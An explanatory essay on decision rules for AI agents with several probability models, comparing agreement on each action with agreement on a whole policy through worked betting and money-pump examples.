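# Should an AI agent with several models require them to agree on each action or on a whole policy?

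## What does it mean for an agent to act only when all its models agree?

In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent facing uncertainty holds a single probability distribution over the ways the world might be and picks the option with the highest expected value under it. Economists, statisticians and, more recently, AI researchers have also studied agents that hold several distributions, assign them no weights, and depart from what they are already doing only if the change has a higher expected value under every distribution. This rule is attractive for AI safety because it makes an agent cautious. The agent won't take a gamble that looks good under one distribution but bad under another that it finds just as plausible.

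A model is one probabilistic account of the world that the agent treats as plausible. Machine learning can easily produce sets of such models. One method in *probly* (2026) trains ten versions of the same predictor and treats everything between their predictions as plausible. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the top ones until they cover, say, 95% of its belief. Statisticians call the resulting set a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member holds one complete set of opinions. This comparison makes it natural to speak of models agreeing or voting, where a model's "vote" is the result of an expected-value calculation.

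An agent could weight its models and average them into one distribution, which would let it use the standard theory, but the result is only as well founded as the weights. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Averaging with guessed weights treats uncertainty as if it were risk. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) similarly criticizes learners that treat a single estimate as true and ignore their uncertainty about it.

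### The unanimity preference

Suppose all the models share one utility function u, so that they differ only about what is likely and never about what is good. For a model m and an option f, the expected utility E_m[u(f)] is the sum, over all states of the world, of the probability that m gives the state times the utility of what f yields there. The unanimity preference then takes one line:

The agent prefers f to g if and only if E_m[u(f)] > E_m[u(g)] for every model m.

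Two bets on a coin of unknown bias show how this works. Bet A loses 10 units of utility if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails. Bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. These payoffs come from the Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of a 2010 argument by the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose the agent has two models, one that puts the probability of heads at 0.2 and one that puts it at 0.8.

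| Option | Model 1 (heads 0.2) | Model 2 (heads 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse (status quo) | 0 | 0 |
| Bet A | 10 | −5 |
| Bet B | −5 | 10 |

Model 1 ranks A above refusing and model 2 ranks it below, so neither option beats the other in both columns and the two are incomparable. The same is true of B and refusing, and of A and B. Adding every model in between (heads at 0.3, at 0.55, and so on) would not change these comparisons. Expected value is linear in the probabilities, so if two models agree on a ranking, every weighted average of them does too. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same linearity to compute the bounds of a whole credal set from the finite list of models that generates it.

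Incomparable options differ from tied ones because a small improvement to one option always breaks a tie but may leave incomparable options incomparable. Suppose a bet wins or loses 10 on a coin that is fair in both models. The bet is worth 0 in each model, the same as refusing, so the two options are tied. Adding 1 to its payoff makes it worth 1 in each model, and the agent now prefers it. Adding 1 to bet A raises its values to 11 and −4, so the models still disagree about whether to take it. Model 2 would favour bet A only if the bonus exceeded 5.

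A behaviourist will object that the agent has to do something, and that whatever it does reveals its preference. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, accepts a version of this: if choice defines preference, then no options are incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that insensitivity to small improvements is itself a difference in behaviour. The behaviourist seems right about one isolated choice, but the difference does show over several. An agent might refuse to swap A for B plus 1 when it holds A, and refuse to swap B for A plus 1 when it holds B. To fit the first refusal, a complete ranking would have to put A at least level with B plus 1, and therefore above B. To fit the second, it would have to put B above A for the same reason. No single ranking can do both, unless it changes with what the agent holds.

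The distinction matters when AI developers train systems on human judgements. They commonly show a person two answers and ask which is better, without offering the option to say that the two are not comparable. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that a person who cannot compare the answers may choose at random and later reverse her choice. She then looks irrational to the system that learns from her, when she had no preference to report.

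Another rule counts f as at least as good as g when at least one model supports that ranking. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) compares this rule with unanimity. Unanimity is transitive but leaves some pairs of options unranked, while the "at least one model" rule ranks every pair but is not transitive. With the bets, model 1 supports A over B and model 2 supports B over A plus 1, so transitivity would require ranking A at least as high as A plus 1, but no model supports that.

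A better-known alternative judges each option by the model under which it does worst. For example, the agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats several models as admissible without weighting them and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected value. Like the unanimity agent, it would refuse both bets in the table. The two agents differ if each already holds A and is offered B plus 1 in exchange. The worst-case agent swaps because its worst case improves from −5 to −4, while the unanimity agent keeps A because the swap loses 14 under model 1.

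### Bewley's theory: incomplete preferences and inertia

The best-known treatment of the unanimity preference is a 1986 discussion paper by the economist Truman Bewley, published in a journal in 2002. Bewley dropped one of the usual axioms of expected utility, completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. He kept the rest, so preference is still transitive, more utility is still better, and mixing two options with the same third one in the same proportion still does not change their order.

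Bewley derives the set of models from these assumptions. The gambles that the agent prefers to getting nothing form an open convex cone: if two gambles are in it, so are their mixtures and any scaled-up or scaled-down version of them. By a standard separation theorem, there is then a closed convex set of probability distributions such that a gamble is in the cone exactly when every distribution gives it a positive expected value. Completeness holds exactly when the set contains a single distribution. Bewley credits most of the mathematics to earlier authors. An AI designer can therefore justify unanimity by dropping one axiom, completeness, from expected-utility theory, rather than adding unanimity as an ad hoc safety device. Completeness is arguably the axiom that is hardest to defend as a requirement of rationality.

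The ranking on which all the models agree does not always settle what to do. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) describe this unanimity ranking as the part of a decision that one could defend to any reasonable person. They worry, however, that someone eventually has to decide, and that a well-reasoned ranking with gaps may have little to do with what that person decides. They compare the problem with criminal law, where a court often cannot prove guilt or innocence and the law fills the gap with a default verdict of not guilty.

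Bewley's default is the status quo, meaning whatever the agent keeps or goes on doing if it approves no change. His inertia assumption is that the agent accepts an alternative only if it prefers that alternative to the status quo. In the table, it refuses A and it refuses B. He acknowledges that the axioms don't require this, since choosing an option incomparable to the status quo would be just as rational: "Inertia is an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality."

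Making the assumption precise turns out to be awkward, because an agent that planned its whole life in advance would have no obvious status quo. Bewley offers three versions. In one, a new alternative arrives by surprise, the agent having given it probability zero, and the status quo is the plan it was already following. In another, the agent foresees the new alternatives but uses them only where doing so beats leaving them alone, judged from the moment they arrive. The loosest version concerns an agent that cannot plan for everything and makes approximate plans as it goes, which it abandons only for an improvement. (A companion paper, Part II, takes up problems that unfold over time.)

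Bewley himself says that such a theory predicts less than the standard one. Knowing the agent's preferences does not let an observer predict its decision, because the theory identifies only the decisions that no alternative beats and those that improve on the status quo. Two agents with identical preferences may choose different options from the same menu, and neither will then want to switch to the other's choice.

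The testable predictions come mostly from inertia. An agent with the two models above will buy a ticket that pays 1 on heads if the price is under 0.2 and sell one if the price is over 0.8. It does not trade at prices in between. Two agents that follow this rule will bet against each other only if one's lowest probability for the event is higher than the other's highest. Bewley thought this a better fit to ordinary life, where people constantly disagree but rarely bet on it. He conceded that the indeterminacy might be a defect. It may be tolerable in a theory of how investors behave, but someone who builds an agent has to remove it because the program must output some action.

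### Decision trees, policies and new evidence

So far the agent has faced one choice. A decision tree represents several choices, branching wherever the agent acts or observes something. A history is the sequence of actions and observations leading to a given point in the tree. A policy specifies what to do after every possible history, including those the agent will never reach if it follows the policy. Bewley calls a policy a program, and he lets an agent pick one by lottery. Since each model assigns probabilities to the branches, it also gives every policy an expected utility. The unanimity preference therefore applies to whole policies just as it does to single bets.

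The agent learns as it moves through the tree, and the standard assumption is that it updates each model separately. If m is a model and E is the new evidence, the updated probability of X is m(X and E) divided by m(E). The agent drops any model in which E had probability zero.

Suppose the agent can run a test before it bets, and under both models the test has an 80% chance of identifying the side on which the coin will land. If the test points to heads, the probability of heads rises from 0.2 to 0.5 under model 1 and from 0.8 to about 0.94 under model 2. Bet B is then worth 2.5 under model 1 and about 13.5 under model 2, so the models agree on taking it. By symmetry, they agree on bet A if the test points to tails. Before the test, the policy "run the test, and bet on the side it points to" is worth 10 under each model, compared with 0 for refusing everything. The models therefore agree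 on the policy at the start and on each action when its turn comes.

Models that all approve an action can also come to disagree about it after new evidence arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White about a fair coin and a claim X. Someone who knows whether X is true paints the coin to hide which side is heads, and writes X on one side and not-X on the other, with the true one on heads. Every model gives heads a probability of one half. The coin lands with X facing up, which means it landed heads if and only if X is true. A model that gave X a probability of 0.2 therefore now gives heads 0.2, and a model that gave X 0.8 gives heads 0.8. If not-X had come up, the two figures would be swapped. Before the toss, a bet that wins 12 on heads and loses 10 on tails was worth 1 under both models. Afterward, whichever side is showing, it is worth 7.6 under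 one model and −5.6 under the other. This effect is called dilation. White considers it an objection to using sets of probabilities, while defenders reply that each model has updated correctly.

An option is undominated, or maximal, if no available alternative is better in every model, which is a weaker condition than being best. All three options in the table are undominated. Adding "A plus 1" to the menu makes A dominated, because the improved bet is better under both models. Seeing this requires comparing the two bets model by model, because their ranges overlap (−5 to 10 for A and −4 to 11 for A plus 1). Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares maximality with several rival criteria. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) defines one of them, E-admissibility, which keeps only the answers that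 are best under at least one distribution in the set.

Without the test, the two bets arrive one after the other, on the same toss. The agent must act at the start, after accepting A, and after refusing A. With two actions at each of these three histories, it has eight policies, but they lead to only four results: A alone, B alone, both bets, or neither. Taking both yields 5 however the coin lands, so it is better than taking neither under every model, and refusing both is dominated.

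Yet if the agent considers the offers one at a time, its models never agree on accepting either bet. They disagree about A, and they disagree about B whether or not the agent has taken A. If it has, adding B lowers model 1's expectation from 10 to 5 but raises model 2's from −5 to 5. Bewley proved that an undominated policy can also satisfy his second version of inertia, but only by assuming that the payoffs of successive alternatives are independent. He noted that without an assumption like this, such a policy may not exist. Here both bets depend on the same toss, and checking the cases confirms that no such policy exists. The agent must give up either inertia at each offer or an outcome that is better according to every model. Which one it gives up depends on whether its models must agree on each action or on the whole policy.

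## How do agreement on each action and agreement on a whole policy differ?

The designer of an agent that acts on the agreement of its models has two choices to make. The first is whether to use the models to compare single actions or whole policies. The second is whether, when the models disagree, the agent stays with the status quo or picks any option that no alternative beats in every model. Together, these choices give four possible rules.

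- Strict step rule: take an action only if every model ranks it above the status quo at that moment.
- Permissive step rule: take any action that no available alternative beats in every model.
- Strict policy rule: adopt an undominated policy that every model ranks above keeping the status quo throughout. If there is none, keep the status quo.
- Permissive policy rule: adopt any undominated policy.

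Applying Bewley's inertia assumption to each offer as it arrives is the same as using the strict step rule. The permissive rules let the agent choose either option when its models disagree.

### The two bets

The standard example for comparing the rules comes from *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010). It uses the two coin bets from before, but replaces heads with a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A pays 15 if H is false and loses 10 if H is true. Bet B pays 15 if H is true and loses 10 if H is false. The agent is offered A, decides whether to take it, and is then immediately offered B. It knows all of this in advance, it learns nothing about H between the two offers, and its utility is linear in money.

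The probabilities differ slightly from those for the coin. Elga's agent has a probability for H that ranges from 10% to 80%, and checking the two ends is again enough to tell whether a ranking is unanimous. Model 1 therefore gives H a probability of 0.1, and model 2 gives it 0.8. Under model 1, A is worth 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 10 = 12.5.

| Result | Model 1 (H 0.1) | Model 2 (H 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 12.5 | −5 |
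| B alone | −7.5 | 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Under the strict step rule, the agent refuses A because model 2 values it at −5. When B arrives, the agent holds nothing and model 1 values B at −7.5, so the agent refuses B too. It ends with 0, although both models value the two bets together at 5. If it had accepted A by mistake, it would still have refused B because of model 1's valuation, and would have held only A.

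Under the permissive step rule the agent may accept or refuse A, since neither choice beats the other in both models. The same goes for B, whatever the agent did about A. All four results are possible, including neither. Elga counts rules proposed by Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and I. J. Good among those that let an agent refuse both bets, so the permissive step rule has had serious defenders. (His own labels differ from the ones used here. He calls these rules permissive, and he calls a rule strict if it fixes exact betting odds, for example by betting on the midpoint of the range.)

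The policy rules compare the rows of the table. Taking neither bet loses to taking both in each column, and no other row loses to another in both columns. The permissive policy rule therefore excludes only taking neither. The strict policy rule also requires every model to rank the policy above taking neither. A alone fails because of its −5 and B alone because of its −7.5, so only taking both passes.

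Applying the rules to whole policies instead of single actions therefore makes the permissive rule allow less and the strict rule allow more. The second effect matters to a designer who chose the strict rule out of caution. Under that rule, an agent that votes on policies accepts bet A even though model 2 expects A to lose 5, because it relies on accepting B later to make up the loss.

The strict policy rule selects a single result here only because the table leaves out lotteries, which Bewley's agent may use. An agent that takes both bets with probability 0.8 and A alone with probability 0.2 expects 6.5 under model 1 and 3 under model 2. This lottery also beats taking neither bet in every model, and taking both for certain does not beat it in every model. The rule would allow any lottery between both bets and A alone that gives A alone a probability below 0.5, and any lottery between both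 bets and B alone that gives B alone a probability below 0.4. The agent takes at least one bet in all of these lotteries.

*Combining Bets* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, makes a related point with two bets at the same stakes. It may be reasonable to turn down either bet by itself, but not to turn down both when they are offered together. The strict step rule handles the pair correctly if the agent can accept both bets in a single action. When the options are A, B and "A and B", both models rank "A and B" above the status quo, so the agent takes it. When A and B come as two separate offers, the agent takes neither, even though it could get the same results by using two actions instead of one.

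### Does it help if the models look ahead?

The strict step rule might fail only because it is short-sighted. The agent knows that B is coming, so each model's value for accepting A could include what happens afterward. This requires forecasting what the agent will do about B, and several forecasts are possible. Model 1 favours A under every forecast below, so only model 2's figures matter.

| What model 2's calculation assumes about B | Accept A | Refuse A |
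|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it values A alone) | −5 | 0 |
| The agent will do whatever is best by model 2 | 5 | 10 |
| The agent will refuse B, because model 1 ranks it below the status quo | −5 | 0 |
| The agent will take B if it holds A, and otherwise refuse B | 5 | 0 |

In the second row, B is the best continuation under model 2 whether or not the agent holds A. Accepting A then leads to both bets, worth 5, and refusing A leads to B alone, worth 10. The third row is the accurate forecast for an agent that follows the strict step rule, and it gives the same figures as no foresight. None of this changes the result, because holding A lowers the expected value under model 2 by 5 as long as the agent will do the same thing about B in either case.

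Accepting A comes out ahead only in the last row. But an agent that follows the strict step rule will not behave as that row assumes. Once it holds A, adding B is a loss of 7.5 under model 1, so the agent declines B. To make the forecast come true, the agent would have to accept B at the second offer despite that loss, because of a decision about the whole sequence, which amounts to a vote on a policy. Offering B first only swaps the roles of the two models. Under model 1, accepting B would then be worse than refusing it on each of the first three forecasts.

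### Normal form and extensive form

Decision theorists describe the two levels as two ways of solving a decision tree. The step rules produce an extensive form solution, which removes some of the options at each decision point, though never all of them, and the agent picks from the rest when it gets there. The policy rules produce a normal form solution, which is a set of policies, and the agent picks one at the start and follows it. *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) uses these definitions to study choice rules that leave some options unranked.

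For the two bets, it is possible to rewrite the verdict of the permissive policy rule as instructions for each decision point:

- Accept or refuse A.
- After accepting A, accept or refuse B.
- After refusing A, accept B.

The last instruction looks odd. Once the agent has refused A, it can only choose between B and nothing, and its models disagree about which is better. If someone had offered it only B, the rule would have let it refuse. It has to accept B only because it was earlier offered A, which it can no longer take.

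Huntley and Troffaes call a rule subtree perfect if this never happens. The name adapts "subgame perfect", a game theory term that goes back to Reinhard Selten. The definition compares two solutions at each point in the tree that a permitted policy reaches. The first comes from solving the rest of the tree as a separate problem, using whatever the agent has learned by then. The second comes from solving the full tree and keeping what the permitted policies prescribe from that point on. The rule is subtree perfect if the two solutions match at every such point in every tree.

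The permissive policy rule fails the test after the agent refuses A. The rule then permits only B in the full tree, but it permits B or nothing when the remaining problem is treated on its own. The strict policy rule fails after the agent accepts A. Its policy prescribes taking B, but if the rule were applied afresh at that point, the status quo would be A alone, and model 1 ranks taking both bets below that. The agent would end up with A alone, which the rule does not permit in the full tree.

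A counterexample in Huntley and Troffaes has the same structure but uses no probabilities. They count one option as better than another only if it does better in every possible case. Taking both bets is better than taking neither even by this standard, since it yields 5 whether H is true or false. Taking B alone is incomparable with each of those options. So the conflict does not depend on the specific values 0.1 and 0.8.

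### Why a complete ranking is needed

Huntley and Troffaes consider rules that choose policies based on the reward each policy gives in each state of the world. They prove that such a rule is subtree perfect exactly when it meets three conditions. First, the rule must treat two options alike if they give the same reward in every state that is still possible. Second, it must ignore any reward that all the options share in some event. Third, if some options are removed from a set but at least one of the chosen options remains, the rule must choose exactly the previously chosen options that remain.

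Unanimity fails the condition on menus. When the menu is "neither", "B alone" and "both", the undominated options are "B alone" and "both". If "both" is removed, "B alone" is still available, so the condition requires the rule to choose only that. But the models disagree about "B alone" and "neither", so "neither" is now undominated too. Removing an option that the agent had not taken has made a rejected option acceptable. The proof shows that a rule can meet this condition only by picking the top of a ranking that is transitive and complete, and the unanimity preference is not complete.

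Elga remarks that a suitable pair of bets exists for any agent with an imprecise probability for even one proposition. Suppose the models' probabilities for H run from p to q, and let t be a number between them. A bet that wins 1 − t if H is true and loses t if H is false is worth m(H) − t under a model m. The opposite bet is worth t − m(H), so the two values sum to zero. If we add a small bonus e to every payoff of each bet, taking both yields 2e for certain, so every model ranks taking both above taking neither. But if e is smaller than both t − p and q − t, then for each bet, at least one model ranks taking it alone below refusing it. Elga's bets are the case t = 0.5 and e = 0.1, with all payoffs multiplied by 25.

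An agent with a single model has no such problem. Suppose it will face a choice if an event E occurs. The expected utility of a policy splits into two parts:

P(E) × (expected utility given E) + P(not E) × (expected utility given not E).

The policy's choices after E affect only the first part. A policy with the highest total must therefore prescribe the best choice once E has occurred, unless E has probability zero. *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2012) gives an example of this exception, in which a branch with no chance of occurring offers a choice between options worth 1.2 and 1. The two policies tie in the full tree because the branch adds nothing to either total, although the option worth 1.2 is clearly better if the agent does reach that branch.

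An agent with a single probability h for H values bet A at 15 − 25h and bet B at 25h − 10, so it accepts A if h is below 0.6 and B if h is above 0.4. It therefore takes A alone when h is below 0.4, both bets when h is between 0.4 and 0.6, and B alone when h is above 0.6, which is also the best whole policy in each range. It never refuses both, because every h is below 0.6 or above 0.4. The unanimity agent refuses both because A has negative expected value under model 2 and B has negative expected value under model 1, even though refusing both is not the best policy under any model.

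### How far apart can the two levels be?

Huntley and Troffaes note that, under the permissive rules, an option that is ruled out when the agent considers the full tree may become acceptable when the agent looks only at what lies ahead, but the reverse does not happen. An undominated policy never prescribes an action that is dominated when the agent takes it, as long as every model gives each observation a positive probability. This guarantee does not hold for the strict rules. In the example of the two bets, the strict policy rule prescribes accepting A and then B, but the strict step rule forbids accepting either bet.

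A complete ranking is necessary for subtree perfectness but not sufficient. The rule that judges each option by its worst model ranks every pair of options, but in one of Huntley and Troffaes's examples, its ranking of two policies reverses partway through the tree. At the start, the first policy has a worst-case value of 0.5 and the second −0.2. After a certain event, these values are −0.4 and 0. The rule breaks the condition on shared payoffs because what would have happened in the other branch affects which model is the worst. The 2012 paper concludes that almost no rule apart from maximising expected utility is subtree perfect in general.

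According to the paper, however, unanimity's failures typically appear in trees where the agent has to decide more than once along the same path. If the agent observes something and then makes a single choice, a rule that picks undominated options can pass the test. Huntley and Troffaes note that such problems are not rare.

Passing the test in a particular tree does not guarantee that the two levels permit the same policies, though. White's painted coin, where evidence makes the models diverge, is an example. If the agent is offered the same bet as before and decides after seeing which side of the coin is up, its four policies have the following values before the toss.

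| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet whichever side shows | 1 | 1 |
| Bet only if X shows | −2.8 | 3.8 |
| Bet only if not-X shows | 3.8 | −2.8 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 |

Never betting is dominated, and the other three policies are not. Once the coin has landed, the models disagree about the bet whichever side is showing, so betting and refusing are both undominated. This matches the full tree, in which some permitted policy bets and another refuses on each side, so the rule passes the test in this tree. But an agent that decides only after the coin has landed may refuse whichever side is showing, and the strict step rule requires it to, which amounts to never betting. Huntley and Troffaes give an example with the same structure, in which E-admissibility allows every option at each separate choice but only two of the four policies in the full tree.

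The 2011 theorem avoids this difficulty because it concerns rules that are subtree perfect in every tree. A policy rule has this property if and only if its normal form solution always has an exact counterpart in extensive form that is also subtree perfect. A designer therefore needs a complete ranking if they want the two levels to agree in every tree and each step to depend only on what lies ahead.

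### Hammond's version of the result

The economist Peter Hammond had reached much the same conclusion in 1988. He started from instructions for each decision point and asked what conditions they must meet. Huntley and Troffaes restate his two main conditions in their own terms. Consistency is subtree perfectness for extensive form solutions. Consequentialism requires that if two trees can lead to the same set of results, acceptable behaviour leads to the same results in both, even if their layouts differ. Levi quotes Hammond's remark that the idea behind consequentialism, that acts are valued by their consequences, is "almost unquestioned" in decision theory.

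Hammond also assumed that the rule applies to every possible finite tree. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a 2026 forum post named after his paper, sets out the premises in a plain-language summary written by an AI model. Hammond called the summary very good. Under these three premises, behaviour must maximise a preference ranking for each event. Adding continuity, so that a small change in the odds cannot suddenly make an acceptable option unacceptable, yields expected utility. Hammond's trees include chance events with known probabilities, which allows him to derive the independence axiom. Huntley and Troffaes assume neither probabilities nor utilities, so they derive the complete ranking from fewer assumptions but cannot derive expected utility. In later work on what he calls prerationality, Hammond again finds that each preference relation must be complete and transitive.

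Each kind of rule violates a different one of his conditions. The step rules are consistent, because their choice at each point depends only on what the agent has and what it can do next. But they violate consequentialism, because the strict step rule accepts the two bets as a package and refuses them as a sequence. The policy rules treat the package and the sequence alike, since they compare only the results that policies lead to. They violate consistency, because what they prescribe at a point can depend on options that are no longer available.

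Huntley and Troffaes consider subtree perfectness desirable and warn against abandoning it without careful thought, partly for practical reasons. An agent whose rule lacks it may have to keep track of offers it has refused, and may have to solve the whole tree again if an unexpected option turns up midway. But if the rule has it, whoever decides how to divide up the agent's options also influences what the agent ends up with. That seems to me the greater weakness for an agent that others can approach with offers.

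A commenter on the forum post reasonably objects that Hammond's theorem shows only how an agent's behaviour can be described, not whether its preferences should be complete. An agent could leave its preferences incomplete and use one fixed ranking to settle every case where its models disagree. If that ranking came from a single weighted average of the models, the agent would satisfy all of Hammond's conditions. But disagreement among its models would then never make it hold back, and the purpose of requiring unanimity was to make it hold back in those cases.

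The remaining option is to restrict the decision trees. Bewley's assumption of independent payoffs does something like this, and it might suit an agent that handles unrelated requests one at a time. The assumption fails whenever one action covers the risk of another, as when someone buys a house and then insures it.

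## Can an agent that checks each action be exploited?

An agent that trades with others may meet someone who wants to profit from gaps or conflicts in its preferences. In a money pump, the agent willingly accepts a series of offers and ends up with something worse, by its own preferences, than what it could have kept. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) illustrates the classic version with a dean and a new professor. The professor prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, and pays $20 for each swap to a preferred contract. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract again and is $60 poorer.

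The dean's trick requires preferences that run in a circle. The unanimity preference is transitive, so it contains no circles, and the trick does not work on an agent whose models must agree. Any risk of exploitation must come from pairs of options that the models rank in opposite ways.

An example with three tickets shows what can go wrong. Suppose a proposition H has probability 0.25 under model 1 and 0.75 under model 2. Ticket A pays 8 if H is false, and ticket B pays 8 if H is true. Ticket A-minus is ticket A with a fee of 1, so it is always worth 1 less than A. The agent can hold only one ticket at a time.

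| Ticket | Model 1 (H 0.25) | Model 2 (H 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 |
| A-minus | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 6 |

Suppose the agent holds A and follows the permissive step rule. A trader offers to swap A for B. The swap loses 4 under model 1 and gains 4 under model 2, so the agent may accept. The trader then offers A-minus for B, which gains 3 under model 1 and loses 5 under model 2, so the agent may accept again. It now holds A-minus, which both models value at 1 less than the ticket it started with. The rule permits this sure loss but does not force it, since the agent could have refused either swap.

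An agent that follows the strict step rule never gives up A. But if it holds A-minus and can get A only by accepting B first, it forgoes a sure gain of 1. Model 1 values B at 3 less than A-minus, so the agent refuses B and is never offered A. It would accept a direct trade of A-minus for A. The agent also forgoes a sure gain when it turns down both of Elga's bets.

The agent can miss a gain much larger than 1. Suppose the last ticket in the chain is A-minus plus a bonus g. If the models evaluate only the next swap, the agent refuses B however large g is. If they correctly predict what the agent will do next, it refuses B only when g is 5 or less, because model 2 prefers B to A-minus by 5 and would block the final swap. With a larger bonus, both models rank the last ticket above B, so both predict that the agent will complete the chain, and both approve the first step. Accurate prediction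 therefore limits the missed gain in this chain to 5, but missed gains still add up over many such chains.

### Why the strict step rule never leads to a sure loss

Let x₀ be what the agent holds at the start, and let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be what it holds after each swap it accepts. The strict step rule allows a swap only if every model ranks the new holding above the old one. For every model m, then:

E_m[u(x₀)] < E_m[u(x₁)] < … < E_m[u(xₙ)].

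The last holding therefore has higher expected utility than the first under every model. A sure loss would lower expected utility under all of them, so it cannot happen. The inequalities also imply the stronger result that the agent cannot end up worse off under even one of its models.

The argument still works if the agent learns between swaps, as long as each model updates by conditioning on the evidence. A model's expected utility at the start is the average of its later expected utilities, weighted by the probabilities it gives to the possible evidence. If the agent swaps only when the new holding is better given what it has learned, each swap can only raise that average. The evidence includes the offer itself, because a trader who knows whether H is true might offer ticket B only when H is false, and a model that ignored this would overvalue the ticket.

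The proof also assumes that the set of models stays fixed. Suppose the agent begins with only model 2, and its developers then retrain it so that it has only model 1. Before retraining, it swaps A for B, because B is worth 4 more than A under model 2. Afterward, it swaps B for A-minus, because A-minus is worth 3 more than B under model 1. Both votes were unanimous, yet the agent ends up with A-minus, which is worth 1 less than A whatever happens. The developers could prevent this by keeping at least one original model in the set throughout. The chain of inequalities would then hold for that model, so the agent could not end up with a ticket that is worse whatever happens, since such a ticket is worse under any model.

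Looking ahead can also break the guarantee if the forecasts are wrong. Suppose a trader offers A-minus for A and promises that the agent may then swap A-minus for ticket C, worth 10 under model 1 and 0 under model 2, or ticket D, worth 0 under model 1 and 10 under model 2. If each model assumes that the agent will then choose the option that model ranks highest, both value the first swap at 10 and approve it. But then model 2 blocks C and model 1 blocks D, so the agent is left with A-minus. If the models had forecast the agent's actual behaviour, they would have rejected the first swap. With correct forecasts, the guarantee holds because the agent can always refuse every later offer, and it gives up that option only for something that every model ranks higher.

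The guarantee is relative to what the agent would have had if it had refused everything, so it doesn't protect against someone who can make refusing worse for the agent. If a trader credibly threatens to destroy ticket A unless the agent pays 1, refusing leaves the agent with nothing, and paying passes the check under both models.

### Is a permitted loss exploitation?

Gustafsson wants to show that rationality requires complete preferences. By his standard, the agent in a money-pump argument must end up paying for something it could have kept for free. The agent must also know every offer in advance, because losing to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality.

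The sequence from A to B to A-minus is one of Gustafsson's examples. He calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump, where a souring is a version of an option that is certainly worse in some respect and otherwise the same. He distinguishes forcing pumps, in which rationality requires the agent to go along at every step, from non-forcing pumps, in which going along is never irrational but the agent could also rationally refuse at some step. The three tickets make a non-forcing pump. A central objection in *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay written for the AI safety community, is that the agent could refuse either swap without acting against its preferences. Gustafsson agrees that such a pump is a poor way to exploit anyone, because a trader who gives up B in the hope of selling A-minus may find that the agent keeps B.

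The permissive step rule allows these swaps but doesn't force them. How much that protects the agent depends on how it picks between options that its models don't rank. If it tosses a coin at each offer, it completes the pump only a quarter of the time. But a trader who can repeat an offer for free will almost always succeed, since the chance that the agent refuses ten times in a row is less than one in a thousand. The trader can then offer B with a larger fee, then A with a still larger one, and so on without limit. As long as the fees on the two tickets stay close together, the models keep disagreeing and the rule keeps allowing the swaps.

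An agent that knows the offers in advance could protect itself by refusing the first swap. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this. He reasons that it is irrational to end up with A-minus when A was available for free, so if the agent's preferences are rational, at least one of the two swaps must be irrational. It must be the first, because by the time of the second swap the agent can no longer get A and does not rank B and A-minus against each other. He adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent does afterward, so the first swap is irrational even if the agent would have kept B.

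He also proposes a more general rule, which he calls precautionary backward induction. The agent works backward from the last offer and lists the results that each action may lead to, given the choices it could rationally make later. It must not take an action if some result of that action is worse than some result of the alternative, and no result of the alternative is worse than any result of that action.

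This rule does well on the examples so far. An agent that has A refuses B, because refusing leads to A, while accepting may lead to B or A-minus. An agent that has A-minus accepts B, because accepting may lead to B or A, while refusing leaves it with A-minus. The rule also handles Elga's two bets. Refusing the first bet may leave the agent with neither, which is worse than having both, and no possible outcome of accepting is worse than any possible outcome of refusing. The agent must therefore accept the first bet and may accept or refuse the second, so it always ends up with at least one.

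But Gustafsson shows that an agent this careful is open to a forcing pump, the Precaution Money Pump. The pump uses two more tickets. One is A with a fee of 2, worth 4 and 0 under the two models. The other is B-minus, which is B with a fee of 1, worth 1 and 5. The agent holds A and knows it will receive up to four offers. The offers stop if it accepts one.

| Offer | Ticket offered in exchange for A | Model 1 | Model 2 |
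|---|---|---|---|
| First | A-minus | 5 | 1 |
| Second | A with a fee of 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Third | B | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | B-minus | 1 | 5 |

The agent reasons backward:

- At the fourth offer the models disagree about A and B-minus, so it might choose either.
- At the third offer, refusing might therefore lead to B-minus, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything better than B. It would have to take B.
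- At the second offer it would in effect be choosing between B and A with a fee of 2. The models disagree, so it might choose either.
- At the first offer, refusing might therefore lead to A with a fee of 2, which is worse than A-minus, and could not lead to anything better than A-minus. It has to take A-minus.

So the agent pays 1 at the first offer, even though it could have kept A for free by refusing all four. Each step follows from the precautionary rule, and the trader never has to hand over B.

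An agent that follows the strict step rule refuses every offer and keeps A. It knows it would refuse B-minus at the fourth offer, so it has nothing to guard against at the third, and the reasoning never starts. Gustafsson considers a similar reply, in which the agent is certain it will follow some tie-breaking rule later. He answers that his argument makes no assumption about what the agent expects to do. In his view, the agent has to guard against taking B-minus at the fourth offer because that choice would still be rationally permissible. This is hard to accept if the agent's program determines what it will choose, because the agent would be paying to avoid a choice it knows it will not make.

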